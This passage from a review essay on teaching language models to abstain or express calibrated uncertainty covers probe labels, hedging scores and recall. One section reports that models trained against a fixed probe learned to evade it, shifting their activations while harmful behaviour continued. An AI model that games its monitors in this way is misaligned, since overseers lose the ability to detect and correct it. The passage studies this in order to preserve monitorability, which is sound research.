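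The fine-tuning experiments with probe labels do not settle the matter. An and colleagues, like Xi and colleagues, trained their probes to predict whether the model's answers would be right, so those labels are estimates of *p*. Their successes support using hidden states to predict output. None of the fine-tuning experiments discussed here tested the stronger position. To do that, researchers would have to label questions by whether the model had encoded the fact, for example with the passages used in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, and compare the result with labels based on *p*.

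### Whether training against a probe makes it unreliable

Any use of hidden states in training also risks making probes of those states unreliable. Suppose a developer rewards a model for answering only when a probe's reading is above 0.75. The model could learn to abstain when it is likely to be wrong, or it could learn to produce hidden states that give a high reading on every question. In the second case, the training would fail and the probe would no longer be useful as a monitor.

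The risk depends on how the developer uses the probe. An and colleagues, like Xi and colleagues, used their probe only once, to write labels before fine-tuning. Training therefore did not reward the model for changing its hidden states to evade the probe. Those states may still drift, which could make the old probe inaccurate.

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) tested the riskier design, in which the probe's score is itself the training signal. The researchers trained models to move their activations to the harmless or honest side of a probe's boundary. If *z* is the probe's score for a token, with positive values indicating the unwanted property, the penalty for that token was

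$$\max(0,\; 1+z)$$

When the probe stayed fixed, the models soon learned to evade it, moving their activations across the probe's boundary while much of the harmful behaviour remained. Updating the probe after every change to the model substantially reduced harmful responses. The same method made Qwen3-14B less likely to contradict its stated beliefs under pressure. Probes trained afterwards could detect harmfulness and dishonesty about as well as probes on the original models.

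This result is encouraging, but it may not carry over to abstention. The researchers could reuse the same labelled examples for every update because a harmful text remains harmful even as the model changes. The questions a model can answer do change during training, so a developer would have to keep grading new answers to keep the probe accurate.

The training method may matter too. In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025), probes could still detect toxicity after training on preferences between responses, but supervised fine-tuning with a probe penalty led to partial evasion of the probes. The study used a model of about 1 billion parameters and did not examine factual knowledge.

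The closest evidence on factual errors comes from *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026), a Goodfire study in which Gemma 3 12B wrote long factual answers and probes flagged claims that were probably false. The model then chose whether to maintain, retract or correct each flagged claim, and other probes rewarded successful retractions and corrections. These reward probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model as it processed the new text, so the model in training could raise its reward only by writing different text, not by changing its own hidden states.

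After training, the researchers used the reward probes to choose the best of 32 attempts at each retraction or correction. The success rate was essentially the same whether the probes read the trained model or the original, so the probes had kept their ability to rank attempts. However, this check used a single training run, and Prasad and colleagues say that more optimisation could change the result. The full system reduced hallucinations by 58%, but only 10 of those 58 points came from the model making fewer false claims unaided. Most of the rest depended on the probes continuing to flag errors after training.

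### Expressing uncertainty while still answering

Yona and colleagues argue that a model has a third option besides answering or abstaining, which is to answer and say that it is uncertain. Suppose a model has 60% confidence in each of a group of answers, and 60% of them are correct. A strict abstention policy withholds them all, including the correct ones. If the model gives the answers and marks them as uncertain, the user gets both the useful information and a warning. Yona and colleagues compare this to a doctor who separates a firm diagnosis from a hypothesis.

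Their goal is "faithful uncertainty", which means that the confidence in a model's wording should match how consistently it gives the answer. For a claim *A* and *k* further sampled answers, they define intrinsic confidence as the share of samples that do not contradict the claim:

$$\text{conf}(A) = 1 - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathbb{1}[A \text{ contradicts } A_i]$$

Another model then estimates the probability a reader would assign to the claim based only on its wording. The faithfulness score is 1 minus the average gap between this estimate and the share of samples that agree with the claim. If six of ten samples agree with "BMW", a flat "It's BMW" that reads as 95% certain scores 0.65, while "I think it's BMW, but I'm not sure" scores 1.0 if it reads as 60% certain.

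The decision rule shows when a hedge is worthwhile. Suppose a hedged answer earns only 0.8 points if it is right, because the user has to check it, and loses 0.5 if it is wrong. A plain wrong answer still loses 3. These values are invented, but with them each option scores best over some range of *p*.

| Chance of being right | Plain answer | Hedged answer | Abstain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | −2.20 | −0.24 | 0 |
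| 0.60 | −0.60 | 0.28 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0 |

With these values, hedging is best when *p* is between about 0.38 and 0.93. Abstention is still useful below that range, so faithful uncertainty reduces the need for "I don't know" without eliminating it.

The benefit disappears if hedges carry little information. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that 75.3% of models' wrong answers contained no hedge. If a user ignored every hedged answer, 40.2% of the remaining answers would still be wrong, compared with 64.0% of the hedged ones. Unprompted hedging had an AUROC of 0.56 for separating right from wrong answers. Yona and colleagues report that leading models score 0.5 to 0.7 on a version of their measure that weights all confidence levels equally, where 0.5 means wording is unrelated to confidence.

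Yona and colleagues consider this solvable because a model needs only to report its own consistency, not to know what is true. The weakness of this goal is that a model that gives the same wrong answer every time has an intrinsic confidence of 1, so it scores well for sounding certain. Yona and colleagues accept that such "honest mistakes" will remain, but reply that faithful wording at least identifies the answers on which the model is inconsistent.

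Training could also teach a model to sound uncertain without reflecting its actual uncertainty. For example, it might hedge whenever a question mentions a rare name, whatever its own sampled answers would show. Yona and colleagues recommend causal tests of whether the wording depends on the model's internal state. Users may also dislike constant hedging, although a model can express doubt about a single date or name and state the rest plainly. Xi and colleagues add that people may trust a model more once it states calibrated confidence, which would make its remaining errors more harmful.

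Yona and colleagues measure intrinsic confidence by sampling answers, so their target is a pattern in the output. A probe may give a different result, as it did on "BMW".

### Improving recall before teaching abstention

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* gives a reason to postpone choosing between the two targets. If leading models have encoded nearly all the facts in a test but fail to recall many of them, each improvement in recall reduces the number of questions that call for abstention. It also changes which questions those are, so some labels collected beforehand will be wrong. On this view, a developer should first improve recall, by training or by letting the model think, and then label the questions the model still fails.

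Models with better recall would still need to abstain on many questions. Even with thinking, GPT-5 did not reliably know roughly 16% of the facts in WikiProfile, and Gemma 3 27B did not know roughly 55%. Most of the abstention experiments used models smaller than Gemma 3 27B.

More thinking can also make abstention worse. Yona and colleagues cite several studies in which extended reasoning increased hallucinations or made models less willing to abstain. They suggest that these models reason their way to wrong answers because training rewards ending with an answer. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* warns that relying on correct answers a model infers without having encoded the fact may also promote hallucination. The best solution is to treat recall and abstention as successive steps, and to train the model to judge its answer again after it has finished thinking. Nothing in the two papers, which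 share Gal Yona as an author, makes better recall incompatible with honest uncertainty.

### Three difficult cases

The positions are easiest to compare on questions where a model's output doesn't match what it knows internally. In the table, a wrong answer loses 3 points.

| Training target | Fact encoded but never generated | Lucky guess | Confident error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct output | Abstain | Abstain, if the label reflects many attempts | Abstain, if the model can learn to recognise the error |
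| Encoded facts | Answer | Abstain | Answer if the right fact is stored |
| Faithful uncertainty | Give the usual wrong answer, hedged if it varies | Offer it as a guess | State it firmly |
| Better recall first | Think, then decide | Think, then probably abstain | Correct it if the right fact is stored and thinking finds it |

In the first case, "I don't know" is the right response by the decision rule, since any answer the model gives will be wrong. Whether it is also honest depends on whether "know" means being able to give a fact when asked, which is what most users want to find out, or merely having it stored. "I can't recall" would be more exact, and Yona and colleagues want models to match their wording to the cause of their uncertainty like this. But a model could say this truthfully only if it could distinguish a fact it can't reach from one it never learned. The probe in *Inside-Out*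 identified the right answer only after someone had supplied it as a candidate, so the result does not show that a model can make this distinction from the question alone.

The answer changes if thinking would help the model recall the fact. Suppose a model is right on 10% of a group of questions when it answers directly. After thinking, it has a 95% chance of being right on half of them, stays at 10% on the other half, and can tell which half is which. Answering directly scores −2.6 points per question and abstaining scores 0. Thinking first and then answering only the half it is likely to get right scores 0.5 × (0.95 − 0.15), or 0.40. Thinking is therefore worthwhile if the penalty for it is below 0.40 points per question. An immediate "I don't know" would accurately describe what the model can answer without thinking, but it would mislead a user who took it to mean that the model had tried.

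Suppose a correct answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses three. If a model guesses a musician's record label with a 5% chance of being right, its expected score is 0.05 − 3(0.95), or −2.8. Reinforcement learning would therefore discourage the guess over many attempts, even though it occasionally earns a point. With no penalty for errors, reinforcement learning would encourage the guess, because correct guesses would earn a point and wrong ones would lose nothing.

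All four approaches fail to some degree on confident errors. Penalising wrong answers discourages them but gives the model no way to identify them, and Cheang and colleagues found that refusal training did not single out errors based on real associations. Xi and colleagues' probe also gave such errors fairly high confidence, so a threshold strict enough to withhold them would withhold correct answers too. Better recall may correct an error if the model has stored the right fact, as a model that answers "Chicago" for Obama's birthplace probably has. Otherwise, the model needs new knowledge or an outside source.
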